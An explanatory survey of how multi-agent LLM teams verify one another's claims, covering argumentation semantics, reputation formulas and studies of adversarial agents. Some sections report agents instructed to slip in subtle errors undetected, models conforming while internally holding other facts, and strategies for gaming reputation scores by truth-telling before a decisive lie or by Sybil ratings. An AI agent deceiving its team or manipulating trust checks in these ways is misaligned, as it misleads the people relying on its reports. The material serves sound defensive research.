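# Verifying agents' claims in multi-agent argumentation: reputation, belief checks and correction

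## What has to be verified when agents argue

In multi-agent argumentation, several agents try to settle a question by making claims, giving reasons for them and objecting to one another's claims. The agents can be people or programs, but in most recent work they are large language models, each running in a loop with tools such as a search engine or a log reader. A *claim* is a statement that an agent puts forward as true and that others may build on, and its *source* is the agent or person it comes from. The subject draws on formal logic for rules that determine which arguments survive a given set of objections, and on research on trust for when one party should take another's word. Designers need both because an agent in a shared investigation reasons largely from things it has not seen itself.

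### Why agents depend on one another's claims

Developers usually divide an investigation among agents because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and many questions need more. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research, starts several subagents with their own context windows, and receives condensed findings from them. Anthropic reports that this arrangement beat a single agent by 90.2% on its own internal evaluation. One question asked for every board member of the companies in the Information Technology S&P 500. The team answered it by splitting up the list, whereas a single agent searching step by step failed. Multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as ordinary chats.

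The lead agent saves effort by not reading what its subagents read, so it depends on their reports. If a subagent lists eleven directors for a company that has twelve, the lead agent can't tell from the list that one is missing. It could open every page itself, but then there would be little point in having subagents.

Sometimes agents have different evidence from the start. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give the example of three agents diagnosing a system failure, one with the network logs, one with the hardware sensors and one with the software exceptions. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks in which every agent receives some facts that all the others have and some that it alone has. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and no agent knows which facts are shared. In one task, four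 agents must choose among three places of refuge. One agent knows that the river has reached just below the level of the bridge to one of them, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Both facts are needed to rule out the bridge. Across 15 models, groups reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts.

That large gap comes mostly from agents failing to ask for and share information. HiddenBench plants no falsehoods, so an agent that believed everything it heard would do fine. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing verification. They built team decision tasks from real contracts, company filings, medical papers and code. Splitting the necessary facts among agents lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points, and making the agents extract those facts from source material lowered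 it by a further 19.9 points. The researchers also tracked "error uptake", in which a later agent uses an incorrect or unsupported claim from an earlier message.

To measure the effect of error uptake, Park and colleagues froze the agents' messages, deleted the later sentences that built on an earlier error but kept the error itself, and regenerated only the final decision. With Qwen3-235B agents, success rose by 5.7 or 7.6 points, depending on which model made the final decision. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, the gains were 2.5 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Adding sentences that correctly combined the agents' facts raised success more in every condition, by 5.7 to 17.7 points. An agent that ignored its colleagues would therefore avoid their errors but lose the larger benefit of combining their facts with its own.

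It does matter which colleagues an agent hears from, though. In one arrangement of tax cases, some agents held none of the necessary facts but had plenty of source material to talk about. When Park and colleagues removed those agents' messages, success rose from 21.2% to 68.9%. The experiment doesn't show whether the messages lowered success because they were long, or because they were distracting or contradictory.

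### Arguments, attacks and the grounded set

When some of what agents have told one another conflicts, one has to decide which claims can be accepted together. The standard formal answer comes from Dung (1995), who set out in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* to make precise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. An *argument* is generally a set of premises that someone offers in support of a conclusion, and the premises may be other agents' claims. Dung's theory, known as abstract argumentation, ignores the contents of arguments and needs only a list of arguments and a list of *attacks*. One argument attacks another if it gives a reason to reject the other.

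In a hypothetical example, a service fails on the same day its operators installed a software update, and three agents investigate.

- Agent 1 reports that errors began after the update. Argument P: the update caused the failure.
- Agent 2 reports that errors began before the update. Argument Q: the update did not cause the failure.
- Agent 3 reports that agent 2's clock was wrong. Argument R: the time on which Q rests is unreliable.

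P and Q attack each other, since their conclusions cannot both be true. R attacks Q, and nothing attacks R.

A set of arguments *defends* an argument if the set attacks everything that attacks that argument. Write F(S) for the collection of all arguments that a set S defends. The *grounded* set is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, meaning that it contains exactly the arguments it defends. *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2017) gives a procedure for finding it, which starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly until nothing changes.

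F(∅) = {R}. The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only those arguments that have no attackers, and R is the only one.

F({R}) = {P, R}. The one attacker of P is Q, and R attacks Q, so R defends P.

F({P, R}) = {P, R}. Nothing has changed, and the procedure stops.

R and P are therefore accepted, and Q is rejected. Q could be accepted only if the set contained an argument that attacks R, and no argument does.

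The rule is cautious. *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (2025) describes the grounded set as what a maximally skeptical reasoner should accept. For example, without R, P and Q attack each other, so neither is free of attackers, F(∅) is empty, and the reasoner accepts nothing. Dung also defines a more permissive notion, the preferred extension, which is a largest possible set that contains no internal conflict and defends all its members. Without R there are two, {P} and {Q}, and a reasoner could consistently hold either. For operators deciding whether to undo an update, the cautious rule seems the better default, though it may leave them with nothing to act on.

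One more report can also undo the acceptance of an argument it does not attack. Suppose a fourth agent says that agent 3 examined the wrong machine's clock, and call this argument T. T attacks R, so the procedure starts with F(∅) = {T}. T does not attack Q, so P has lost its defender and drops out, leaving {T} as the grounded set.

In the original example, P was accepted because the only argument against it was rejected, which does not establish that P is true. R does not show that agent 1's clock was right. A failure can also follow an update without resulting from it, but no agent raised that objection, so it does not affect the calculation.

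A more basic limitation is that the result depends on accepting every report without checking it. In Dung's theory the role of an argument is "solely determined by its relations to other arguments", not by its source. If agent 3 had made up the story about the clock, the three steps above would give the same result. Chang, Harvey and Ghose, in *Source Sensitive Argumentation System*, complain that the source of an argument plays a minimal role in most argumentation systems. Amgoud and Demolombe (2014), in *Arguing about Trust in Information Sources*, make a similar point about formal models of dialogue, which mostly assume that agents are trustworthy and accept whatever they hear unless it contradicts what they already believe.

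This objection is to treating the result as a finding about the software update, not to Dung's mathematics itself, which determines which arguments can be accepted together given the attacks. Later versions of the theory let a preference between two arguments cancel an attack. That preference can come from a *reputation*, a score for a source computed from its past claims or from others' ratings of it.

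### Mistaken sources and lying ones

If agent 2's report is false, the agent may have read a bad clock and honestly passed on what it read, or it may have seen the errors begin after the update and reported the opposite.

Amgoud and Demolombe separate these cases by splitting trust into parts. Trusting a source's *sincerity* means believing that if it says something, it believes it. Trusting its *competence* means believing that if it believes something, that thing is true. Together, these give trust in its *validity*, the belief that if it says something, that thing is true. So when a source has said something false, either sincerity or competence has failed, but the falsehood alone is not enough to tell which. R, the report about the clock, is evidence of a failure of competence, but agent 2 may also have been lying.

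An agent can also say something true while lying. For example, an agent whose clock is wrong may lie about its reading and happen to give the correct time. An *honesty check*, which tests whether a source believes what it says, therefore differs from a test of whether the claim is true.

Q is out either way, but an investigator should care whether agent 2 had a slow clock or lied, because the two cases call for different repairs. If its clock ran forty minutes slow, someone can add forty minutes to every time in its log and keep using it. A lie can't be corrected this way, and a lie about times also casts doubt on agent 2's other claims. *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation* (2019) builds this into a formal model, in which detecting deception changes how trustworthy an agent appears and may change which arguments the others accept.

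An agent that lies about some things, however, may still be believable about others. Amgoud and Demolombe define trust relative to particular propositions. In their example, a patient may fully trust a doctor's competence to diagnose cancer and still not believe the words "you have no cancer", because he suspects that the doctor wants to spare him bad news. The patient has no such reason to doubt the doctor about a broken wrist.

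### Splitting into camps and agreeing on an error

False claims do the most damage when they affect the conclusions of the whole group. An investigation fails by *divergence* when its agents settle on incompatible conclusions or move together away from the truth. An observer would see disagreement in the first case and agreement in the second.

In the update example, the agents would split into camps if some settled on P, the rest settled on Q, and further evidence no longer moved either side. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) use a mathematical model to show that this can happen even when agents share all their evidence and have the same aim. Their simulated investigators treat evidence as less certain when it comes from someone whose beliefs are far from their own. Such a community can split permanently, and its beliefs are typically less accurate as a result.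 The model does not show how often this happens among real investigators.

The agents would agree on an error if they all accepted P because of R, and R was false. Researchers have measured how often language models agree on wrong answers in *multi-agent debate*, where several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and combine the results. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, ran four-round debates among three different models, mainly on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Of the cases where the models disagreed at first, 23.9% ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer.

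That number needs careful interpretation because questions that divide three models are probably harder than average, so we should expect more errors on them. Debate followed by a majority vote was also still the most accurate of the standard methods that Wang and colleagues compared. But the number is evidence against the common design choice of stopping the debate and acting as soon as all the agents agree.

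Agents can also converge without simply giving in to their peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) studied groups of five GPT-4o agents and found that agents who adopted a peer's answer sometimes corrected an error, sometimes introduced one and sometimes replaced one wrong answer with another. When at least one peer had the right answer, helpful changes outweighed harmful ones after the analysis accounted for how much support the agent's first answer had.

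Agents may also agree without being fully persuaded. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers unanimously asserted a wrong answer while the experimenters read the tested model's internal activations. In all four models, agents that gave in still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer, even when the experimenters hid that answer from them. Representing a fact doesn't establish that an agent believes it, and strengthening the representation brought agents back to their original answer in only two of the models. Still, such an agent is not simply mistaken, and calling it a liar assumes more about its beliefs than the experiment shows.

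Counting the agents' answers immediately shows when they have split into two camps, but it can't detect an error they all share. Pressure to agree might end the split, but it could well produce such an error.

### Three kinds of check

People face the same difficulty when they listen to each other. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* summarises a psychological account in which listeners protect themselves through "epistemic vigilance". On this account, they are more wary of sources they have little reason to trust and of claims that do not fit their beliefs, and they look for counter-arguments before accepting what they hear. Groups of artificial agents can use much the same checks.

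A check of the source's record measures how often agent 2's earlier reports were right. It uses trust in the source as a stand-in for the quality of the information, which Cerutti and Pearson note in *Supporting Scientific Enquiry with Uncertain Sources* is common when there is too much information to assess directly. A *belief check* compares the claim with what the checker already believes or has observed, such as its own error log from the same morning. Correction by others passes the claim to another agent or a human expert, who might read agent 2's clock again and report how far off it is.

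## Scoring a source by its record

Measuring how often agent 2's earlier reports were right requires deciding what counts as right. The obvious standard is correctness, where the record-keeper marks each report true or false once somebody establishes the truth. In the update example, the operators might find a second log, timestamped by an accurate clock, that shows when the errors began. This standard measures what an investigator wants from a source, but it covers only claims whose truth someone eventually learns. If those are mostly the easy ones, a good record on them is weak evidence of the source's reliability on the rest.

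### What the score rewards

The record-keeper can measure agreement with other agents much sooner, since this only requires comparing reports. But agreement is misleading when the other agents share an error, and an agent gets no credit for information that only it has. In the HiddenBench task about the places of refuge, for example, no other agent could have confirmed the report about the dam.

Iyengar (2026), in *Trust via Reputation of Conviction*, instead proposes scoring a source by whether its claims are later vindicated. Suppose agent 2 attaches its log to its claim. Independent sources then examine both together, and agent 2's reputation improves if they come to agree with the claim. Iyengar calls the probability of such agreement the source's "conviction", but the term does not refer to how firmly the source believes the claim.

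The attached evidence lets a source be judged right even when it disagrees with the consensus. If the others judged agent 2's claim without seeing its log, they would mark it down for disagreeing with them, even if the log would have changed their minds. If they saw only the log, they would wrongly accept that the errors came before the update, because agent 2's clock runs slow. Iyengar adds that checking a supplied proof usually takes less work than constructing one.

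Iyengar also weights claims by how settled they are. Let p be the probability that independent sources would call a claim true. The certainty of the claim is 1 − H(p), where H is the binary entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0 or 1. The weight is the claim's certainty before the source gave its evidence times its certainty afterwards. If agent 2's evidence moves p from 0.1 to 0.99, the weight is 0.53 × 0.92 = 0.49, and agent 2 gets substantial credit for overturning the consensus. If p starts at 0.5, the initial certainty is zero, so agent 2 gets no credit even if its evidence settles the question.

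Iyengar regards this as an advantage because it suspends judgement of sources on contentious claims, but for a shared investigation it looks more like a defect. Contested claims are the ones the team needs help with, yet a source can earn nearly full weight by repeating what everybody already accepts. Vindication is also still a kind of agreement, and Iyengar concedes that the consensus can be wrong if every available way of observing something has the same bias. The argument is theoretical and includes no experiment on how such scores would behave among real agents.

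### Counting correct and incorrect claims

Once there is a standard, the record consists of r claims that met it and s that did not. The plain fraction r/(r+s) is a poor score for short records, since a source that has made one claim and got it right would score 100%. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, which they designed for online marketplaces, use a formula that is more cautious when there is little evidence:

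score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

| Record | Plain fraction | Beta score |
|---|---|---|
| No claims yet | undefined | 0.50 |
| 1 of 1 correct | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 of 10 correct | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 98 of 100 correct | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The formula in effect starts every source with one correct and one incorrect claim. It comes from assuming that the source has some unknown chance p of being right each time, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any evidence. After r correct and s incorrect claims, the probability of each value is proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^s. This is a beta distribution, and the score is its mean. *Trusted AI and the Contribution of Trust Modeling in Multiagent Systems* (Cohen, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2019) describes this function as central to many later methods for modelling trust between agents.

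The score alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A source with no record scores 0.50, and so does one that was right 100 times out of 200. The standard deviation of the distribution is 0.29 for the first source, which could turn out to be excellent or useless, and 0.035 for the second, which is almost certainly about as good as a coin toss. A designer should therefore store r and s as well as the score.

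The formula also assumes that p never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out about the Beta model in general. This is a strange assumption for a software agent, whose developer may replace its model or tools overnight. Jøsang and Ismail address this with a *forgetting factor*, λ, between 0 and 1. Before adding each new result, the record-keeper multiplies the existing r and s by λ, so a claim made k claims before the latest one has weight λ^k.

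Suppose a source is right fifty times in a row, and then a faulty update to its log reader makes the next ten claims wrong. With λ = 1, which weights all past claims equally, the score is 51/62 = 0.82, and the source still looks reliable. With λ = 0.9, r has shrunk to about 3.5 and s has grown to about 6.5, so the score is 0.37.

Forgetting also caps the score. With λ = 0.9, r can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so even a source that is always right can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92. A rule that accepts only sources scoring above 0.95 would therefore reject every source. At λ = 0 only the latest claim counts, and the cap is about 0.67. Jøsang and Ismail suggest setting λ by how quickly the designer expects sources to change, which is sensible but requires some knowledge of that rate in advance.

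### Halving a source's weight after each error

A Beta score rates one source at a time and does not specify what to do when sources disagree. The weighted majority algorithm, from *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992), keeps a score for each source and uses the scores to choose an answer. It applies to a series of yes-or-no questions that every source answers.

1. Give each source a weight of 1.
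2. On each question, add up the weights on either side and adopt the answer with the larger total.
3. When the truth comes out, multiply the weight of every source that was wrong by 1/2.

After three errors, a source's weight is 1/8. Four such sources together weigh 0.5, so one source with no errors outvotes them. Under a plain majority vote, the four would win every time, and the group could be wrong on every question even though one member was always right.

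Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, gives a short proof that this can't happen to the weighted vote. Let n be the number of sources, m the number of mistakes made by the best of them, and M the number made by the weighted vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side. Halving that half removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M mistakes the total weight is at most n × (3/4)^M. The best source alone still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total cannot be smaller than that. Hence (1/2)^m ≤ n × (3/4)^M, and solving for M gives

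M ≤ 2.41 (m + log2 n).

With eight sources, the best of which makes five mistakes, the weighted vote makes at most 2.41 × (5 + 3), or 19 mistakes. Doubling the number of sources adds only 2.41 to the bound. Littlestone and Warmuth show that n, the number of sources, can be divided in the bound by the number of sources that make at most m mistakes. If four of the eight sources make at most five mistakes, the bound falls to 14. These guarantees hold however the questions arise and whether or not the sources err independently.

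They need at least one good source. If the best of eight is wrong on 40 questions out of 100, the bound is 103 mistakes, which is useless because it exceeds the number of questions. Charikar's notes include a randomised version with a tighter bound in this case. It follows one source, picked with probability proportional to its weight. If it multiplies the weights of mistaken sources by 3/4, its expected number of mistakes is at most about 54.

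Repeated halving makes it hard for a source to regain influence. Twenty errors reduce its weight to about a millionth, and if it then becomes the most accurate source, it will have almost no effect on the vote until the others have also made many errors. Littlestone and Warmuth address this by not cutting any weight that has already fallen below a small fixed share of the total. The forgetting factor has a similar effect.

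The hardest condition to meet is in step 3, which requires the truth to be known after each round. Benchmarks with answer keys meet it. In an investigation, the truth may emerge months later or not at all, and often the feedback is a human expert's verdict, so any errors in it pass into the weights.

Another condition is that every source answers every question. The algorithm counts only errors, so a source that was right 98 times out of 100 has the same weight, 1/4, as one that was right 8 times out of 10. This can happen when agents divide an investigation among themselves, and an agent could then protect its weight by saying very little. The Beta score also counts correct claims, so it is the better choice in that case.

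### Passing trust along a network of raters

Both methods assume that somebody keeps a record of every source. In a large network, an agent knows only the sources it has dealt with. It must ask other agents about the rest, and their opinions may be unreliable. Jøsang and Ismail discount each rating by the reputation of its rater. Under their formula, one favourable rating from a rater with three good reports and no bad ones counts as half a rating, and the same rating from a rater with no record counts as zero.

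*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) extends this idea to chains of raters of any length. The algorithm was designed to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks, in which users' computers ("peers") download directly from one another. Each peer scores every other peer by subtracting the number of unsatisfactory downloads from the number of satisfactory ones, and replaces any negative score with zero. It then divides each score by the total of its scores, so that its ratings sum to 1. The division stops a peer from gaining influence by giving enormous ratings.

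Suppose agent 1 gives 0.75 of its trust to agent 2 and 0.25 to agent 3. Agent 2 gives 0.2 of its own trust to agent 4, and agent 3 gives agent 4 0.8. Agent 1 has never dealt with agent 4, but it can calculate a rating from what the others report: 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Each repetition of the calculation brings in the opinions of agents one step further away. Under mild conditions, the ratings settle on the same list of scores whichever agent starts. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, they settled in fewer than ten rounds.

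Two peers that rated only each other would break this scheme, since they would keep any trust that reached them and pass none on. Kamvar and colleagues therefore choose a few peers to trust in advance, such as the network's designers, and return a fixed fraction of all trust to them in each round. They report that the method sharply reduced fake downloads in simulations, even when up to 70% of peers colluded. But it depends heavily on which peers are chosen, and they warn that no pre-trusted peer must belong to a colluding group.

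An EigenTrust score is also harder to interpret than a Beta score. All the scores in a network add up to 1, so 1,000 equally good peers would each score 0.001, and so would 1,000 equally mediocre ones. An investigator can use the scores to rank sources, but not to estimate how likely a claim is to be true.

A further assumption is that peers who provide good files also give honest ratings. This is plausible enough for file-sharing but less so for an investigation, because reading a log accurately and judging whether a colleague has done so are different skills, and an agent may have only the first.

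### A scoring system for teams of language models

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, applied scoring to teams of five language models. The agents answer a question, in most versions after exchanging messages, and a coordinating model combines their answers while taking account of each agent's credibility score. All scores start at 0.5. A judge then gives the team's answer a reward between −1 and 1, and each agent's score changes according to how much it contributed:

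new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward),

where η is a small constant that sets the speed of learning.

When the agents work separately, Ebrahimi and colleagues measure each agent's contribution by its Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in reward when its answer is added to its teammates' answers, taken over every order in which the answers could be added. Suppose one agent is right, another is wrong, and their combined answer is wrong. The right agent alone would earn 1, the wrong agent alone −1, and both together −1. The right agent changes the reward by 1 if added first and by 0 if added second, so its contribution is 0.5. The wrong agent changes it by −1 if added first and by −2 if added second, so its contribution is −1.5.

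Anyone who copies the published formula should check the signs. The reward is −1, so multiplying it by these contributions lowers the right agent's score and raises the wrong one's. Ebrahimi and colleagues may have avoided this problem in practice, since their appendix describes contribution as the size of an agent's influence, whether good or bad.

When agents talk to each other, their answers depend on who is in the team, so the Shapley calculation would require rerunning the discussion for every possible subset. Instead, a language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the messages and assigns the contributions. The paper's worked examples of this version do not follow the formula either. In one, the team wrongly answered C, and the scores of two agents with zero contribution rose by about 2%, although under the formula they should not have changed. The numbers fit a rule that first subtracts the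 average contribution of 0.2, so that an agent gains from a team's error if it contributed less than average. That could well be a better rule, but in the same example GPT-4o mini assigned a contribution of exactly 0.2 to the agent that had answered C throughout, so that agent lost nothing and kept the highest score in the team.

In the main experiments, three of the five agents were adversaries, told to introduce subtle errors without revealing it. The questions came from two sets of math problems (GSM8K and MATH), a multiple-choice test of high-school mathematics and statistics, and a set of open-ended research questions. Ebrahimi and colleagues used three small models as agents because stronger models resist this kind of interference better.

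Giving the coordinator scores raised accuracy in nearly every combination of model, task and communication pattern. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 agents went from 65% to 75.5%, and Llama 3.2 agents that passed messages along a chain went from 23% to 43%. The exception was Mistral agents in a chain, which lost 7 points on the research questions.

On GSM8K, however, a plain majority vote beat the scoring system even though most of the voters were adversaries. This may be because adversaries often drifted towards the correct answer in their messages, either because the honest agents persuaded them or because they were trying to avoid detection. Adversaries that held their position would be a harder test. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy with scores stayed near 31% as the number of adversaries rose from one to four, while the methods without scores never passed 24%, but guessing among the four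 options would give 25%.

The scoring system also performed better in a chain with four adversaries and one honest agent. In that comparison, only the scored team's agents spoke in order of credibility, so the speaking order may explain part of the advantage.

The system depends on its judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the judge, GPT-4o mini, with the much weaker Llama 3.2, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 team on GSM8K fell by 54%. On a set of programming problems, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that did not work. A single Llama agent solved 32% of a sample of these problems before any discussion, whereas the scored teams solved 16% or 12%. A better judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it might then make more sense to give the task to the judge instead of the team.

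### New sources and new subjects

The Beta formula gives a source with no record a score of 0.50. A source that has been right in two of ten claims scores 0.25, so it could double its score by returning under a new name. Jøsang and Ismail rule this out by assuming that the system authenticates its participants and that nobody can change identity.

EigenTrust takes the opposite approach. Kamvar and colleagues hold that newcomers should gain no advantage from being new, and peers give no trust to a newcomer that nobody has rated. They give none to a peer with a bad history either, so such a peer gains nothing by changing its name. But the scores don't distinguish honest newcomers from known offenders. In an investigation, that could mean ignoring the one agent that has just arrived with new evidence.

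Testing a source before it joins partly avoids this dilemma. Iyengar recommends independent certification on a defined set of claims, and Cohen and colleagues suggest using an AI system's test logs as its initial record. An agent that gets 16 of 20 test claims right would start at 17/22 = 0.77. But the test claims may be easier than real ones, or the agent may have met them in training, a problem Iyengar raises with public benchmarks. Jøsang and Ismail's system can give some feedback less weight. If each test claim counts as a quarter of a real one, then r = 4 and s = 1, and the agent starts at 5/7 = 0.71. Real results will soon outweigh the test results.

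Cohen and colleagues add that for a system trained once, the logs should come only from tests of the finished version. For one that continues to learn after release, they would accept its whole training history, as long as the scoring method eventually stops penalizing early mistakes.

An established source is still a newcomer on subjects it has made few claims about. Suppose an agent has been right on 90 of 100 claims about network logs and on 1 of 4 about hardware sensors. Its pooled score is 92/106 = 0.87, which would lead another agent to accept its next claim about a sensor. Scored separately, it gets 0.89 for networks and 0.33 for hardware. Iyengar defines reputation over a particular "realm" of claims because a source can do well on average and still be systematically unreliable on the specific claims that matter.

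Splitting the record also leaves less evidence in each part. Four claims about sensors are already few, and if the designer kept a separate score for every model of sensor, nearly all the scores would be 0.50. A reasonable compromise is to start each new subject with a fraction of the agent's overall record. At one tenth, the agent's network record contributes 9 correct claims and 1 incorrect one, and adding the four sensor claims gives 11/16 = 0.69. Whether that is better than 0.33 depends on how far skill with network logs carries over to sensors, which the designer would have to find out from other agents that have worked on both.

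## How reputations are gamed, and what the defences achieve

A reputation system uses a source's past claims to predict how reliable its next one will be. The prediction gets worse when the source knows it is being scored, because it can choose its claims to influence the score. It might tell the truth until others rely on it and then lie, or give false ratings of other sources, or do either under many names. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists these attacks and assumes that the attacker knows the system's rules. That assumption seems right for software agents, since they may well have read the system's documentation.

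### Telling the truth until a lie pays

Suppose a source has been right in 98 of 100 claims, for a Beta score of 0.97. If it then tells five lies and the record-keeper catches them all, its score falls only to 99/107 = 0.93. A team that accepts claims from any source scoring above 0.90 will accept eight lies before it stops. The source would have to tell 96 lies in total to bring its score down to 0.50.

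Forgetting old claims speeds this up. With a forgetting factor of 0.8, a source with a long clean record has r = 5 and s = 0, and scores 6/7 = 0.86. Three lies reduce r to 2.56 and raise s to 2.44, which lowers the score to 0.51.

Honest sources also lose reputation quickly when they make mistakes. One honest mistake lowers the same source's score from 0.86 to 0.71, and a second straight afterwards lowers it to 0.60. Without forgetting, one more mistake would have lowered the score of the source with 98 correct claims by about 0.01. The record-keeper can't treat the honest source more leniently, because the record doesn't separate mistakes from lies.

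Forgetting also helps the liar recover its reputation. Eight true claims bring its score back from 0.51 to 0.80, so a source can lie in bursts and rebuild its score in between. A designer can respond by lowering scores quickly and raising them slowly, but then honest mistakes hurt a source's score even more.

These numbers are for a case in which someone catches every lie and every claim counts equally. A source that needs to deceive the team only once can build a good score by telling the truth about routine matters, such as whether a server is running, and then lie about the claim that decides whether the operators undo the update. No score computed from past claims can prevent that first lie. It would be safer to check any claim that would do serious harm if false, whoever makes it, and use reputation to save effort on the rest.

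### Witnesses who misreport

Many systems compute a source's score from other agents' ratings, and those agents can lie too. For example, a source with eight good reports and two bad ones has a Beta score of 0.75. Twenty false good ratings would raise the score to 0.91, and twenty false bad ones would lower it to 0.28.

In *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, Yu and Singh (2003) studied how an agent can learn which witnesses to discount. An agent that has never dealt with a provider asks witnesses that have. Each witness has a true rating x of the provider, between 0 and 1, and reports it in one of four ways. The constant α sets how much a witness exaggerates.

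| Witness | Report | Report when x = 0.9 and α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | x | 0.90 |
| Complementary | 1 − x | 0.10 |
| Exaggerates upwards | x + α(1 − x) | 0.91 |
| Exaggerates downwards | x − αx/(1 − α) | 0.80 |

Every witness starts with a weight of 1. After dealing with the provider, the asking agent compares each witness's report p with its own rating ρ and multiplies the witness's weight by 1 − |p − ρ|/2. This rule adapts the weighted majority algorithm to answers on a scale. If the agent's rating is 0.9, a witness that reported 0.1 loses 40% of its weight, and one that reported 0.8 loses 5%.

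A testimony has three parts that add up to 1: belief that the provider is trustworthy, belief that it isn't, and an uncommitted remainder. The agent multiplies both beliefs by the weight it gives the witness and adds what they lose to the remainder. At a weight of 0.2, a testimony of 0.8 for, 0 against and 0.2 uncommitted becomes 0.16, 0 and 0.84. The agent therefore treats a discredited witness as one that knows very little. This discards some information, because a witness that always reports the reverse of the truth would be as useful as an honest one to an agent that spotted the pattern.

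Yu and Singh simulated 100 agents, of which 70 were honest and ten practised each of three kinds of deception. Ten randomly chosen agents predicted the ratings of all the others. Their average error started at about 0.31, was about 0.17 after 5,000 rounds, and fell below 0.05 after 8,000. By round 5,000, the complementary witnesses' average weight had fallen to about 0.2, while the honest witnesses had kept nearly all of theirs. Asking more witnesses made little difference. Going from one to six cut the error at 5,000 rounds from 0.20 to 0.17.

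Catching liars may explain only part of the improvement. The agents began with no experience of one another, so the witnesses could also base their reports on more experience as the rounds went by. Yu and Singh report no run with the weights held fixed for comparison.

Each simulated liar also lied in the same way every time, which made it easier to detect. Yu and Singh expect that witnesses who lie only sometimes would lose weight too, but they did not simulate any. A witness that rates strangers honestly and lies only about its partner would still have nearly its full weight when it lied. The method also requires the asking agent to deal with the provider afterwards and judge how it went. As with a Beta score, a discredited witness can start again under a new name.

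### One party with many names

*Sybil identities* are multiple identities that one party runs so that it counts as many sources or raters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that they can distort any process that treats the number of agents as a signal, including majority votes and reputation scores. Its example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Running that many agents is not dishonest in itself, but agents run by the same person do not provide independent opinions.

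In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured reputation gaming in ERC-8004, a public registry where anyone can register an AI agent and rate other people's. The registry runs on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers that charge a small fee for each entry. They collected all registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the registry's launch in early 2026 to 13 May 2026. The registry stops an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, but an owner can get round this by opening another account.

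| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of giving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

These reviewers may not all have been Sybils. A new account needs money before it can pay fees, so Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent money to each reviewer's account, who had first funded that sender, and so on, and flagged reviewers whose chains led back to the same account. A shared source is good evidence that accounts are connected, but it doesn't prove that the same party controls them. Customers of a currency exchange, for example, might all receive their first coins from the exchange's account without knowing one another.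 The rule excludes automated contracts as funders, but not an exchange's ordinary account. It can also miss Sybils, since a careful attacker could fund each account from a different source.

Some of the reviewers' behaviour is hard to explain as coincidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a contract. Every account gave a score of 100 to each of ten agents, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 connected reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all the ratings there, and 73% of their ratings were scores of 70.

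On BNB Smart Chain, a flagged rating of 70 would be an odd way to promote an agent. When Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings there, the scores of agents that still had at least one rating rose by a median of 9.1 points. So the flagged ratings had been lowering these agents' scores, perhaps because an automated program was rating agents indiscriminately. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings look more like deliberate promotion. They reached 81% of the rated agents that had a valid registration and listed a service, and removing them lowered the median score by 15.9 points among those that still had a rating. "Sybil" in the table is therefore best read as "probably not independent", which is still a problem because the score treats reviewers as independent.

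The cost figures matter because one rating can do so much. The registry can report an agent's average rating, and it puts almost no limit on the numbers that reviewers enter. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would take it to zero. Suppose the registry capped ratings at 100. An attacker who wants to raise an agent with n ratings from an average of m to a target τ would then need

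k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

top ratings, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more to reach 90, which would cost about three cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed only one. Using the median of the ratings would be much safer, because an attacker then has to supply about half of them to control the result.

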